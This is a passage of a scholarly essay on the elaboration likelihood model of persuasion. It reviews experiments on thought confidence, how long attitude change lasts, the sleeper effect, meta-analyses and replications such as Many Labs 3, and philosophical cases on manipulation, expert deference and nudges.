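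### Good and bad grounds for confidence

Sometimes people are right to change how much they trust their thoughts. In a 2004 experiment that Petty and Briñol describe, people read strong arguments about the benefits of phosphate detergents and only afterwards learned whether the information came from a government consumer agency or a major phosphate manufacturer. The groups had equally favourable thoughts, but those who learned it came from the agency were more confident in their thoughts and more persuaded. Thoughts based on a manufacturer's claims deserve less trust if the claims may be false.

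A 2006 follow-up used messages about Comfrin, a supposed new painkiller. After reading, people learned that the information came either from a federal research agency or from a class report by a 14-year-old. The agency was more persuasive than the student when the arguments were strong, but when they were weak, people liked Comfrin less if the agency was the source. Tormala and colleagues explain the second result by people's greater confidence in their unfavourable thoughts when the information came from the agency. That response can also be reasonable, because if an expert agency can offer only weak arguments for a painkiller, there may be no good ones, whereas a 14-year-old may have missed them.

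In a 2007 study, information about the source biased people's thoughts when it came before the message, and changed their confidence in those thoughts when it came afterwards.

Nodding, by contrast, gives a listener no information about identification cards or the quality of their own objections. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2023) explain in *Self-Validation Theory* that their theory is less concerned with whether thoughts are accurate than with whether people perceive them as valid. The experiments therefore show when people use their thoughts, but not whether they should.

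The nodding results also complicate a standard way of measuring thought. Researchers usually infer that people thought harder about a message if its effect on them depended more on whether the arguments were strong or weak. Nodding produced the same pattern without changing the number or direction of people's thoughts. A larger effect of argument strength can therefore mean that people thought more or that they trusted their thoughts more. Measuring both people's thoughts and their confidence in them can help distinguish these explanations.

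If we ask whether a message would still work if the audience had more chance to think, we can detect an advertiser's reliance on hurried readers, but we may miss influence through self-validation. Irrelevant sources of confidence mainly affect people with the motivation and ability to think, because only they have many thoughts to trust or doubt. Giving the audience a quiet room and more time could therefore make such an influence stronger.

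All this happens on the central route. The listeners' attitudes depended on their thoughts about the arguments for the cards, yet an irrelevant movement changed how much those thoughts counted. We therefore can't tell from how much people thought whether they responded well to reasons. An irrelevant influence can also improve their judgment as well as harm it. If a student has found a real flaw in a proposal but lacks confidence in it, nodding may help them reject a bad idea. If they have fallen for the argument that the exam will add $6,000 to their salary, nodding will make the mistake worse. A student who correctly suspects that selective universities explain the pay gap might shake their head, lose confidence in that objection, and end up more favourable to the exam than their own reasoning warranted.

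## Follow-up studies of how long persuasion lasts

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes within minutes of the message, but a health campaign usually needs its effect to last until people next see a doctor. Follow-up studies can test the last postulate of *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, that attitudes changed by the central route last longer, resist opposing messages better and predict behaviour better because people have rehearsed the reasons for them.

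A fair test of whose attitudes last longer needs groups that changed by the same amount at first. Suppose one group moves 3 points towards a proposal and later slips back 1, while another moves 1 point and slips back half a point. The first group has lost more points but kept a larger share of its change, so it is unclear whose attitudes lasted better.

### A phone call ten days later

In the first of two experiments published in 1980, Chaiken had students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to trimesters. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. To raise involvement, Chaiken told some students they would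 discuss the same topic at a later session. The others expected to discuss a different topic.

About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked the students for their opinions. The table shows how far the 183 students in the final analysis had moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

| Administrator and arguments | Involved, at first | Involved, later | Less involved, at first | Less involved, later |
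|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likable, six | 2.79 | 3.02 | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Likable, two | 2.20 | 2.48 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlikable, six | 3.28 | 2.15 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Unlikable, two | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

When the administrator was likable, involved students' opinions had shifted by 2.48 points at first and 2.78 points ten days later, while the shift among less involved students shrank from 2.59 points to 1.65 (F = 7.24, p < .01). The initial shifts were almost equal, so this is a fair test of the prediction, and the result supports it.

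When the communicator was unlikable, the advantage disappeared. Opinion change fell from 1.88 to 1.54 among involved students and from 1.18 to 1.00 among less involved ones, and neither drop was significant. The involved students who read six arguments from a man who had just insulted them are the clearest candidates for persuasion by content, yet their change shrank by about a third, from 3.28 to 2.15. That could be chance, since each group had only 20 to 26 students, but the interaction behind Chaiken's conclusion about persistence was only just significant (F = 4.00, p < .05).

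It is also unclear how much the two groups differed. Immediately after reading, involved students responded significantly to the number of arguments but not to the administrator's likability, and less involved students did the opposite. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing reliably, and the two interactions that test for a difference were far from significant (p = .24 and p = .25). The number of arguments can also be a peripheral cue. After ten days it made more difference to the less involved students (about 1.5 points) than to the involved ones (about 0.9), which is hard to explain if its effect is a sign of careful processing.

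Other measures give better evidence that the involved students thought more. They spent longer reading and remembered more arguments, and their favourable thoughts about the message were more closely related to their opinions (r = .41, against .20 among the less involved). But the less involved students may not have been following a rule of agreeing with people they like. Students considered the likable administrator more expert and trustworthy, and his perceived expertise, but not his attractiveness, predicted opinion change among the less involved.

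Chaiken's second experiment gave clearer evidence of an interaction but had no follow-up. Eighty University of Toronto students read either one argument for switching to trimesters from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Among those who read that the change would come in 1985, opinions moved 4.68 points after the single argument and 2.18 after the five. Among those who read that it would come in 1981, opinions moved 2.78 points after the single argument and 3.73 after the five. The 1981 difference was not significant, but the interaction was (F = 4.30, p < .05).

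### Later tests of persistence and resistance

Briñol and Petty cite a 1992 paper by Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty as evidence that attitude changes are stronger when they come from careful thought. It reports that changed attitudes last longer and resist attack better in people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy complex thinking. This fits the ELM, but experimenters can't randomly assign people a need for cognition. People who enjoy complex thinking may also know more or have better memories, which could explain the result.

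A 2013 paper by Cárdaba, Briñol, Horcajo and Petty also relied on measured need for cognition, so it has the same weakness. Participants read either strong arguments in favour of a minority group or a control message. The arguments reduced prejudice equally in people with a low and a high need for cognition, but the reductions lasted longer and resisted later attacks better in those with a high need. Because the initial reductions were equal, the difference in how long they lasted at least can't be explained by one group having changed more.

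Researchers can also study resistance by giving people two opposing messages. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when the first message has more influence on the final judgment, and a recency effect when the second does. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of the messages and the personal relevance of the topic in two experiments. Conditions that encouraged elaboration produced primacy effects, and conditions that discouraged it produced recency effects. People who had thought about the first message presumably had more arguments against the second.

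That is resistance, but it is not obviously good reasoning. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a policy will work, and that the message in favour should triple those odds while the message against should cut them to a third:

For, then against: 1 × 3 × ⅓ = 1

Against, then for: 1 × ⅓ × 3 = 1

A consistent reasoner reaches the same conclusion whichever message comes first. The experimenters chose the order, so it was not evidence for either side. Careful readers who favoured the first message gave it too much weight, just as less careful readers gave too much to the second.

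The link between careful thought and primacy may also be limited to some kinds of judgment. In research on how people form impressions of others, early information usually counts for more when people make little effort. *Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* (2009) supports the idea that rehearsal causes primacy. Consumers gave more weight to the first cue to a product's quality, but they gave more weight to the second when a distraction apparently stopped them from rehearsing the first. These consumers were rehearsing cues, however, so rehearsal can preserve cues as well as arguments.

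Studies cited as evidence on behaviour often measure what people intend to do rather than what they do. Briñol and Petty cite the razor study, in which students said how likely they were to buy the razor. In *Involvement and Need for Cognition as Moderators of Beliefs-Attitude-Intention Consistency*, Verplanken (1989) surveyed 2,439 Dutch residents about nuclear energy and coal, and found that the link between attitudes and intentions depended on both involvement and need for cognition. Because the survey measured existing attitudes, it can't show that thinking about a message strengthened that link. It also measured intentions, which are easier to form than to carry out.

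### Keeping an attitude alive by repetition

Repeating an advertisement can maintain an attitude based on peripheral cues, and small changes between showings may make the repetition more effective. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, found that varying an advertisement's superficial features between showings affected attitudes more when the product had little relevance to the viewers.

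Repetition can also make a statement seem truer, whether or not it is true. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a 2021 study of this effect, discusses the possible explanation that people remember the statement but forget where they heard it, and then attribute it to a more credible source.

Reminders can strengthen resistance too. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested messages that prepare people for misleading claims. In its first study, participants saw a misleading petition about climate science immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after such a message, and some received the message again on day 10 as a booster. The researchers expected that, without the booster, protection would last 10 days but not 30. If persistence depends heavily on reminders, an attitude that remains after a month may reflect how often people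 saw a message more than how carefully they thought about it.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues studied American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between these soldiers and others who had not seen it was larger nine weeks after the showing than five days after. Psychologists call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect when it happens because a reason to discount the message, such as an untrustworthy source, loses its influence before the message does. For example, a reader might find an article about a new drug convincing, then reject its conclusion on learning that the manufacturer wrote it. Weeks later, the reader may recall the arguments without thinking of who wrote them, and be persuaded again.

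*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The table shows the average change between the first and later measurements, in standard deviations.

| What people received | Average change |
|---|---|
| Message with a cue favouring acceptance, such as a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 0.08 |
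| No message | 0.08 |

On average, discounted messages did not become more persuasive over time, since people who had received no message changed just as much. But messages from credible sources became less persuasive, so the gap between credible and discredited sources narrowed.

Discounted messages did become more persuasive over time under particular conditions. When the discounting cue came after the message, and people had the motivation and ability to think about the arguments, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than among people who had received no message. There was no such increase when the cue came first. In an experiment by Mazursky and Schul that Kumkale and Albarracín describe, some people were told to imagine themselves driving an advertised car and to write down their thoughts about the arguments. After a disclaimer, their agreement rose by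 0.59, while agreement among people without these instructions fell by 0.26.

Petty and Cacioppo had predicted that the sleeper effect would require both careful thought and a late cue. The effect is an exception to the rule that persuasion fades, but it fits the ELM's explanation of that rule, because arguments people have thought about outlast an unexamined cue. It also means that a careful reader's attitude can be unstable when the arguments and the cue conflict.

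A different sleeper effect, reported later by Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, is harder to fit into this account. They found that weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time. People may sometimes forget poor arguments before they forget who made them.

Psychologists have long doubted how reliable the sleeper effect is. Reviewers in 1973 advised researchers to accept that it did not exist, and Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that it was very hard to replicate. Their own 17 experiments mostly produced it when the discounting cue came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín found that the same conditions mattered even when those experiments were excluded, so the effect is most plausibly real but modest.

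### Few studies and short delays

Of the data sets in that review, 88 per cent came from university students, and the average delay was 18 days. The typical study had only 27 people in the group that received a discounting cue. Kumkale and Albarracín estimate that people's first and later answers correlate at about 0.42. At that correlation, a researcher would need roughly 150 people in that group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.25.

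The meta-analysis also tests a narrower question than whether attitude change lasts longer through the central route than through the peripheral route. A direct test of that claim needs a persuasive message, a difference in how much people think about it, equal initial change and a later measurement, and few experiments have all four. Chaiken's experiment came close but followed students for only ten days, and Kumkale and Albarracín had to leave it out because it did not report the statistics they needed. Researchers later followed people for two months after they had discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot, which is a long time by these standards.

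Researchers also don't know how quickly the effect of a cue usually fades. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) treats 45 minutes as long enough for the immediate effects of a source's credibility to disappear. But after ten days, Chaiken's less involved students still showed nearly two-thirds of the change that the likable administrator had produced.

### Durability and legitimacy

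In Petty and Cacioppo's exam comparison, the student who has studied will probably give answers that last longer and are more often correct. That is reasonable if the material was accurate, but a student who has studied a textbook full of errors will give wrong answers that last.

How long a belief lasts doesn't show whether the persuasion appealed to reason. Someone who thinks hard about a false promise that the exam will raise their salary by $6,000 may connect it to their loans and career plans, and still favour the exam a year later. A pharmacist may warn a customer not to take two medicines together, and the customer may accept this without knowing the chemistry and forget it within a month. The pharmacist still gave the customer a good reason, and the customer was right to rely on it.

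Warnings about false news can fail in a similar way. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a 2021 study, reports that such warnings help briefly but partisan bias returns with time. If readers remember the story but forget the warning, the story continues to influence them because they have lost a good reason to reject it. A propagandist who expects this can publish a false story, accept the correction, and wait for readers to forget that it was corrected.

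A change that disappears quickly can still be evidence about the persuader's methods. If many customers agree to a contract during a sales visit and cancel it the next morning, the visit probably influenced them in some way that did not last once they had thought overnight. We would also need to know what the salesperson did, because customers also cancel good contracts when they forget a sensible explanation.

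## Pooled studies and replications

Many experiments on the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) had only about 20 people in each group, and several of their key interactions were barely significant. Researchers can check such results by pooling experiments in a meta-analysis, or by repeating one experiment with a much larger sample.

### Three kinds of involvement

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and argued that psychologists had used "involvement" to mean three different things. People can be involved because an issue affects something they hope to get soon, such as a degree. The issue can also touch their lasting values, as abortion does for many people. Or they may expect to reveal their opinion to others who will judge them by it.

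For each study, Johnson and Eagly calculated, in standard deviations, how much more a message persuaded highly involved people than less involved people. A negative number means the message persuaded the highly involved people less.

| Involvement with | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
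| Impressions | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Only involvement with outcomes fits the ELM's basic prediction that people with a stake agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. Johnson and Eagly explain this partly by the topics. Of the 20 outcome studies, 16 used college issues, and 11 of those used comprehensive exams. Few students had a settled view of such exams, so they could base their opinions on the arguments. The value studies mostly concerned social policy, which participants often knew a lot about. In these studies, even strong arguments persuaded highly involved people less, so Johnson and Eagly infer that they were defending their existing attitudes. People who expected to reveal their opinions usually didn't know what their audience thought, and may have preferred a moderate position that would be easy to defend. This last explanation is tentative because there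 were only five such studies.

Johnson and Eagly suspect that the results on outcome-relevant involvement apply mainly when people are forming an attitude rather than changing one. If so, much of the evidence that a personal stake makes people responsive to arguments comes from studies of questions the participants had barely considered.

But resistance can be reasonable. Someone who has followed arms control for years has probably already heard a message's arguments, and so has less reason to change their mind. The value studies can't distinguish such resistance from defensiveness, because most of them grouped people by their own answers instead of assigning involvement at random.

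Values and outcomes can also be hard to separate. One of the value studies asked students at the University of California, Riverside about raising tuition fees, which would have cost them money. Johnson and Eagly counted it as a value study because the issue was publicly controversial and students marched on the state capitol over it.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990, defending a single concept of involvement. Johnson and Eagly had already acknowledged that the ELM could accommodate their results if involvement always increases thinking, while prior attitudes and knowledge bias that thinking when values are at stake.

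Their own figures give this reading some support. If involvement raises agreement with strong arguments by 0.31 and lowers agreement with weak ones by 0.26, the gap between strong and weak arguments grows by 0.57. The same subtraction can be done for values:

Outcomes: 0.31 − (−0.26) = 0.57

Values: −0.28 − (−0.58) = 0.30

Compared with less involved people, those whose values were at stake agreed less with both strong and weak messages, but the strength of the arguments seems to have mattered more to them. This pattern would appear if they thought more about the message but were biased against it. But the evidence is weak, because the strong and weak messages in the value studies came from different experiments on different issues.

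### A gap between research groups

Johnson and Eagly also noticed that the outcome results depended on who ran the experiments. They grouped the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues with one by Leippe and Elkin, because Leippe had earned a doctorate at Ohio State University at about the same time as Petty and Cacioppo. They called this the Ohio State group "merely for convenience". Moving or removing the Leippe and Elkin study made little difference.

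The last column below subtracts the second number from the first, which gives the amount by which involvement increased the effect of argument strength.

| Researchers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Increase in effect of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State group | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Others | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Neither average from the other researchers differed significantly from zero. So the interaction that was clear in the 1981 exam study was large in one group's experiments and almost absent from everyone else's.

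One possible explanation for the Ohio State group's stronger results is that it used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments from the available messages and found no sign of this. The group may also have been better at making students feel involved, but 40 per cent of the outcome studies had no suitable check on involvement, so Johnson and Eagly couldn't test this properly. They also suggest that the Ohio State researchers may have avoided publishing weaker results, while researchers less committed to the theory were willing to report them.

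If the group was better at running the experiments, its figure is the more accurate one, but if it left weak results unpublished, the true effect is probably much smaller than 1.14. Johnson and Eagly point out that they were comparing types of involvement, not testing the ELM, but the gap is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the early experiments.

### Stiff's curve

The ELM also predicts that cues matter less as people think more. Stiff's doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (1985), tested a rival idea in a meta-analysis, and Stiff published a version of it the following year. Stiff took the ELM to mean that people must choose between processing a message's content and processing its cues. Stiff asked why highly involved people couldn't make more effort and process both, and why people who wanted to save effort would process anything at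 all.

Stiff preferred Kahneman's 1973 model of attention, in which people have limited capacity but can divide it between tasks. The pooled results were mixed for the ELM. As involvement increased, the effect of supporting information in the message rose steadily, as the ELM predicts. The effect of the source's credibility rose at first and then fell, whereas a simple trade-off between arguments and cues would have made it fall throughout.

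Petty and three colleagues published a reply to Stiff's critique in 1987. Under the 1986 version of the ELM, people can take in both kinds of information, as the involved students in the razor study did.

The ELM can also explain the curve if a credible source leads moderately involved people to read more closely. Researchers can test this explanation. If it is right, a credible source should make strong messages more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive at moderate involvement. If credibility helped both equally, closer reading could not explain the curve.

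A later meta-analysis is more favourable to the ELM. According to Simply Psychology's guide to the model, Carpenter (2015) combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction that argument quality matters more when people process a message carefully. That makes it less likely that the early findings were flukes. But a meta-analysis has the same weaknesses as the experiments in it, including any reliance on pretested argument strength.

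### Many Labs 3

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris compared students in the top and bottom thirds for need for cognition (enjoyment of complex thinking). The students read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their university. Both groups found the strong arguments more compelling, but the difference was larger in the top third (F = 22.45). This interaction explained about 17 per cent of the variation in their ratings that the experiment's other effects did not explain.

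*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), a project on ten psychological effects at 20 North American sites, repeated the test with 2,365 students. The interaction accounted for about 0.005 per cent of the variation (F = 0.13, p = .72) and was not significant at any site.

The new test differed from the original in several ways. To save time, the researchers measured need for cognition with six questions instead of 34, which made the scores less reliable (0.67, compared with 0.87 for the full scale). A less reliable measure makes an effect look smaller, but we can estimate roughly by how much:

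17 per cent × (0.67 ÷ 0.87) ≈ 13 per cent

The short scale therefore can't explain why the interaction shrank to almost nothing, and neither can including students with middling scores. When Ebersole and colleagues looked only at the top and bottom thirds, as the original researchers had, the interaction was still not significant (p = .29).

A more promising explanation is that the students saw little difference between the arguments. Argument strength accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in 1983 but only 3.3 per cent in the new study. If strong and weak arguments seem much alike, thinking about them more carefully makes little difference. Students also read the arguments as one of several short tasks in a session designed to last about half an hour, which may have discouraged careful reading. However, the interaction was not larger at sites where argument strength had a larger effect.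 If anything, it was smaller (r = −.39, p = .087), though a correlation across 20 sites is imprecise.

### A partial recovery

Petty and Cacioppo responded by listing possible flaws in the new method. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these in an experiment. They found the original interaction with a revised procedure, but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. That seemed to show that changes in method had caused the failure to replicate.

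Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, praised this response as a model of scientific criticism and repeated the experiment at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, the interaction was significant (p < .001). Its effect size was f² = 0.025, or about 2.4 per cent of the variation that other effects left unexplained. But the revised procedure did not work significantly better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = .135).

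The effect of need for cognition is probably real under suitable conditions, but much smaller than in the 1983 experiment. That experiment compared extreme groups, which tends to exaggerate an effect and may explain part of the difference. The proposed explanation for the failed replication in Many Labs 3 remains unconfirmed. A researcher would need about 315 participants, nearly three times as many as in the original experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of the size found in 2017.

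The original experiment's entry in a public atlas of replications, FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists only Many Labs 3 and records its outcome as "mixed". That label overstates the support for the ELM. Students preferred the strong arguments, but any theory would predict this, because researchers had selected those arguments for their appeal. The ELM's distinctive prediction was an interaction between argument strength and need for cognition, and Many Labs 3 did not find one.

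Many Labs 3 also tests the model less directly than a large replication of the 1981 exam study would, because researchers can randomly assign involvement but not need for cognition.

### Whether any result could refute the model

Simply Psychology includes the criticism that the ELM is hard to falsify because one feature can play several roles. If an expert source increases agreement with a message, a defender of the model can say that people used expertise as a cue. If the expert reduces agreement, perhaps people read the message more closely and noticed its flaws. If the expert makes no difference, perhaps people were concentrating on the arguments. Biased elaboration and confidence in one's thoughts are further possible explanations.

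*Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* reports that argument strength plays an important role only at lower levels of anger. The ELM can explain this if intense anger makes people less able to think. But if argument strength had mattered more to angry people, the ELM could have explained that too, because anger might have motivated them to examine the message. The finding therefore supports the ELM's account only if separate evidence shows that the angrier people thought less.

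Researchers can answer the charge by establishing how much people are thinking, without relying on the attitudes they want to explain, and committing to predictions in advance. For an expert source whose expertise is irrelevant to the merits of the proposal, the predictions would be roughly these:

| Amount of thinking | Expert with strong arguments | Expert with weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Little | More agreement | More agreement |
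| Moderate, if expertise attracts attention | More agreement | Less agreement |
| A lot, if the arguments are clear | Little change | Little change |

The middle row is the least secure, because a trusted source can also lead people to check a message less carefully. Researchers would have to establish beforehand whether their source increases or reduces scrutiny. Otherwise they could explain either result afterwards.

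Several results would count against the ELM if they appeared repeatedly in large samples. One is that argument strength matters no more to people who demonstrably thought harder about the message than to people who thought less. Another is that an irrelevant cue sways careful readers of clear arguments as much as it sways people who are barely paying attention. A third is that attitude changes based on cues last longer, without reminders, than equally large changes based on arguments.

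The pooled figure of 0.13 from researchers outside the Ohio State group comes close to the first of these results. It doesn't refute the model, because many of the experiments included no check on whether students given a stake in the issue felt more involved. But if defenders of the model agree on a check in advance, the students pass it, and argument strength still matters no more to those with a stake than to the others, the prediction is wrong.

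## Philosophical tests of the match between the routes and bypassing reason

The match holds only if careful processing is always reasoning and reliance on cues never is. One clear counterexample would refute either claim. Experiments rarely provide one, because researchers can't see exactly why a particular participant agreed with a message. Philosophers therefore use imagined cases, in which they can stipulate what everyone thinks and intends.

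The same cases can also test the claim that influence is manipulative only if it bypasses reason. Anyone who infers that a message treated people fairly because they thought hard about it relies on both this claim and the match between the routes and reason. They assume that a message people think hard about doesn't bypass their reason, and that influence that doesn't bypass reason isn't manipulative.

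| Kind of case | Example | Bearing on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Central, engages reason | A prisoner chooses spinach after thinking about its vitamins | Fits |
| Central, but manipulative | Voters draw conclusions from a candidate's insincere biblical references | Careful thought does not guarantee fair treatment |
| Peripheral, but reasonable | A homeowner trusts an engineer's verdict on a wall | Relying on a cue can be reasoning |
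| Peripheral, bypasses reason | A voter picks the first name on the ballot because it comes first | Fits |

### Giving people reasons to weigh

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas imagines a prison cafeteria whose staff want prisoners to eat better. They give each prisoner one good reason to choose a healthy dish, for instance that spinach contains a lot of vitamins. A prisoner who relates this to their own health and then picks the spinach has taken the central route. Douglas thinks the staff have engaged that prisoner's reason, even if prisoners can't avoid hearing the advice.

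Persuaders can also give reasons without stating them. In another version of the case, the staff put a picture of a healthy-looking heart beside the healthy dishes. McKenna describes a film that shows the horrors of factory farming with very little narration. McKenna argues that viewers who come to oppose factory farming are responding to moral reasons, and no less rationally than if they had read premises and a conclusion. This is consistent with the ELM, whose notion of an argument includes images.

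McKenna uses the film to separate two questions. One is whether the film-makers use rational persuasion, which some philosophers limit to stating reasons openly. The other is whether the viewers' change of attitude is rational. The routes describe how an audience responds, so they can help answer only the second.

### Manipulating people who think

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects the view that manipulators always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. These include the capacities to revise beliefs logically, compare options in light of one's values and act on the resulting judgment. Gorin describes the view as dominant among philosophers.

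In one of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture while promoting his policies, although he is very sceptical about the existence of God. Some of these voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated them. But Jones hasn't bypassed their rational capacities, because his plan depends on their ability to infer that they have a reason to support him.

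The voters could take either route, depending on details the example leaves open. A voter who just warms to a familiar verse is responding to a cue. Another voter may believe that a president's faith affects decisions about schools and courts, and think at length about what Jones would do. For this voter, Jones's apparent faith is an argument, and Jones has manipulated someone on the central route.

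The case refutes the assumption that a persuader who engages people's reason can't be manipulating them. It is still consistent with the claim that careful processing is always reasoning, since the second voter does reason, though from a false belief that Jones encouraged.

Another of Gorin's cases is a stronger challenge to the claim about careful processing. A 90-year-old patient wants a treatment that her doctor considers futile. Instead of saying that 90 per cent of patients survive it, the doctor says, just as truthfully, that 10 per cent do not. The patient decides that it is too risky. If she spends an evening thinking about the 10 per cent who die, she is processing the information carefully, but her decision still depends on the wording. Further thought might also overcome the effect of the wording, if she works out that nine patients in ten survive. Biased elaboration and the head-nodding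 experiments are evidence that real people can think carefully and still respond to things that are not reasons.

In both cases a defender of the dominant view can say that the manipulator has damaged the target's reasoning, either with a false impression or with a misleading frame. Gorin therefore describes someone who plans to tell another person an outrageous lie and spends two months winning their trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin holds that this was manipulation throughout, even though it consisted entirely of good reasons.

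The other person's trust seems less well founded than their other beliefs. Gorin says they had no reason to withhold it, because the lie was never told. But parents have reason to distrust a babysitter who is planning a theft, even if a snowstorm later prevents it. A more cautious conclusion is that people can respond well to every argument they hear and still be badly wrong about the person making those arguments.

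### True facts, carefully chosen

Persuaders can also mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases that meet five conditions:

- The persuader wants the listener to accept a thesis.
- The persuader believes that the thesis is true and justified.
- The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
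- The persuader deliberately leaves this fact out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Suppose that Anna wants Bob to support a flood barrier. She knows that a similar barrier once failed elsewhere, but she thinks that engineers have since fixed the fault and that Bob would make too much of it. Bob starts with even odds that the barrier will work. Anna's other facts multiply those odds by 8, and news of the old failure would lead Bob to cut them to a quarter:

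Without the failure: 1 × 8 = 8, or 89 per cent

With the failure: 1 × 8 × ¼ = 2, or 67 per cent

If Anna is right about the fault, Bob may end up with a more accurate belief because she kept quiet. Breakey still thinks she wrongs him, because she has decided on his behalf how much the fact should count and hidden this from him. Bob may also abandon his belief if he hears about the failure from someone else.

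Giving Bob more time would not solve the problem. Breakey contrasts omissions like Anna's with influences such as catchy jingles and attractive models. People can step back from a jingle and think about the product more objectively, but Anna has interfered with the information Bob would use to do that. To detect her method, we have to ask whether her message would still work if Bob knew more, not just if he had longer to think.

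Not every omission is manipulative under this definition. Nobody has time to mention everything, and people expect a lawyer or salesperson to present one side. Expectations are less clear when a customer's best friend sells cars. The friend might give the same pitch a stranger would get, while the customer assumes a friend would mention the drawbacks. The customer could think about the pitch as hard as a stranger would, but only the stranger would know to look for what was missing.

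Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if the persuader uses only rational persuasion. Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, who wrote the definition of rational persuasion that McKenna quotes, discuss an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs to people in a neighbourhood hit by recession and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, but mentions a plan to cut medical research only at a rally of people worried about the deficit. Mills considers this acceptable because no speech can cover every policy. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician is choosing topics to win votes, so each audience may wrongly assume that there is nothing important to hear about other topics. Their reply is more convincing when people can't easily find out what other audiences heard, as with online advertisements that only the targeted users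 see.

They also imagine a woman who knows that a shop is closed but wants a man to believe it is open. She tells him only true things, such as that it is a weekday and that the shop normally opens at this hour. He may weigh this evidence well and still wrongly conclude that the shop is open. By their definition she has rationally persuaded him, but she has also deceived him.

### Trusting an expert one can't check

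Suppose a homeowner wants to knock down a wall and asks a structural engineer whether it supports the floor above. The engineer says it does. The homeowner looks at the calculations, can't follow them, and accepts the verdict because it comes from an engineer. In the ELM, this is the peripheral route.

Suppose also that engineers are right about such walls 95 times in 100, and that the homeowner would be right 60 times in 100 after studying the calculations. A homeowner who insists on judging the calculations will be wrong 40 times in 100, eight times as often as one who defers. An engineer's verdict that the wall supports the floor is 19 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so the verdict should raise a person's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent.

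If the homeowner defers because engineers are usually right about walls, that is reasoning, so relying on cues can be a form of reasoning. The inference has the same if-then form that Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel attributes to all persuasion. It needn't be conscious. McKenna points out that people often believe what they are told without considering their reasons for doing so, and that their belief is rational if it is responsive to those reasons.

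The peripheral route in the ELM can involve some thought, as long as it isn't about the arguments themselves, so it can include a homeowner who thinks about engineers' track records. A defender of the match might answer that this homeowner is really on the central route, but that would preserve the match only by redefining the routes to fit it.

### Nudges as reasons

Philosophers have argued about cues at length in the debate over nudges, which change the setting of a choice without removing options or changing incentives. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, or a cafeteria may put healthy food at eye level. Parmer holds in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudging works through people's dispositions to decide with specific rules of thumb, much like those in the HSM. Critics worry that nudging undermines people's ability to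 reason well.

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, replies that most nudges work by giving people reasons and "no more bypass reasoning than do philosophical arguments". Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons in proportion to their force, even if it works quickly and unconsciously. People may take a default option as an implicit recommendation, which can be as rational as believing what someone tells them. McKenna largely agrees about pensions, holding that automatic enrolment is some evidence that joining is a good idea if employees have grounds to think their employer isn't taking advantage of them.

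Levy extends the argument to ballot order, a much less promising example. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper have a small advantage. In Australia, where voters must number every candidate, some number them from top to bottom, and by one estimate this "donkey vote" makes up 0.7 per cent of the total. Officials typically list candidates alphabetically or by lot, so coming first is not a good reason to vote for anyone. Levy accepts this, but argues that the process behind the effect may still have the function of responding to reasons.

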